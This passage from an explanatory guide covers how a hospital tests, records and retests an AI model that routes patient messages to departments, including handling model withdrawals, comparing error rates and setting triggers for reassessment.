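Some apparent regressions are random variation between runs. The hospital can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If 12 of the old version's 900 correct answers from the first run are wrong on the second, roughly 12 of the new version's 30 regressions could have happened without any update.

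### When a provider withdraws a model

A hospital may have to replace a model it is happy with because the developer withdraws it. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its service for developers that July. In October 2025, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three models in the emergency triage study that Gaber and colleagues published the same year.

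Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A hospital with 50,000 messages a year would receive about 8,200 in that time. That is plenty for a test, but staff would still have to decide which department was correct for each message in it. A hospital that already has a graded test set could spend the 60 days comparing replacements.

Some providers also offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, alongside dated names for fixed versions. A hospital that uses the general name may get a new model without noticing, so it should use a dated one. An open-weight model gives the hospital more control, because it can run its own copy for as long as it can maintain the computers and software.

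### A record of the choice

A short record lets the next team repeat the decision without guessing at its reasons. If the hospital had chosen Model A with a directory check, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | Sends patients' written messages straight to departments' inboxes |
| System | Model A (dated version), its instructions, the current directory and the directory check |
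| Decisive errors | Messages that leave no department able to act, as defined by staff before the test |
| Limits | 10 serious errors and 30 handovers per thousand messages |
| Test | 1,000 messages, 20% of them describing several complaints |
| Results | 930 right, 40 minor errors, 6 serious errors, 24 handovers |
| Uncertainty | The true rate of serious errors could be as high as 12 per thousand |
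| Rejected option | Model B with directory check: 900 right, 92 minor errors, 6 serious errors, 2 handovers |
| Reason | A makes 52 fewer minor errors in return for 22 more handovers |
| What would reverse the choice | Finding that a handover is more than 2.4 times as bad as a minor error |
| Responsible person | Clinical safety officer |

The entry on uncertainty explains that A has not yet been shown to meet the limit of 10 serious errors. Another 200 messages without a serious error would be enough. Until then, the hospital could run A on trial, with a clerk confirming each department.

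If the hospital keeps its results for Model B, a forced change will be easier because it will already know how its second choice performs. The hospital should also keep both models' answers to every message, because it can't identify regressions from the totals alone.

A supplier to the English health service would need much of this information anyway. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The record also includes which other models the hospital considered and why it rejected them, which a hazard log may not.

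### Events that call for a new test

Any change to the system can change its errors, even if the model stays the same. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* describes DCB0160 as covering "new or modified" systems, and the AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. The hospital should repeat the full test after any change to the model, its version, its instructions or the sources it searches.

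The hospital needs to test the affected messages when the directory or the delivery software changes. If it merged cardiology and chest medicine into one department, Model A might keep using the old names. The directory check would then send every message with an old name to a clerk. If new delivery software lacked the check, nobody would receive those messages.

The mix of messages can also change gradually. In the hospital's test, 20% of messages described several complaints, and Model B becomes the more accurate model when that share passes 35%. Staff could classify a random sample of messages every few months and plan a new test if the share reached 30%.

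Errors in daily use can also provide a warning. At 24 handovers per thousand, the clerk should receive about 100 a month. If the true rate stayed the same, the number would exceed 130 by chance in fewer than one month in 500, so a month like that is a good reason to investigate. This count doesn't include messages sent to a valid but wrong department, so the hospital needs departments to report every message that should have gone elsewhere. It should review any case of serious harm immediately.
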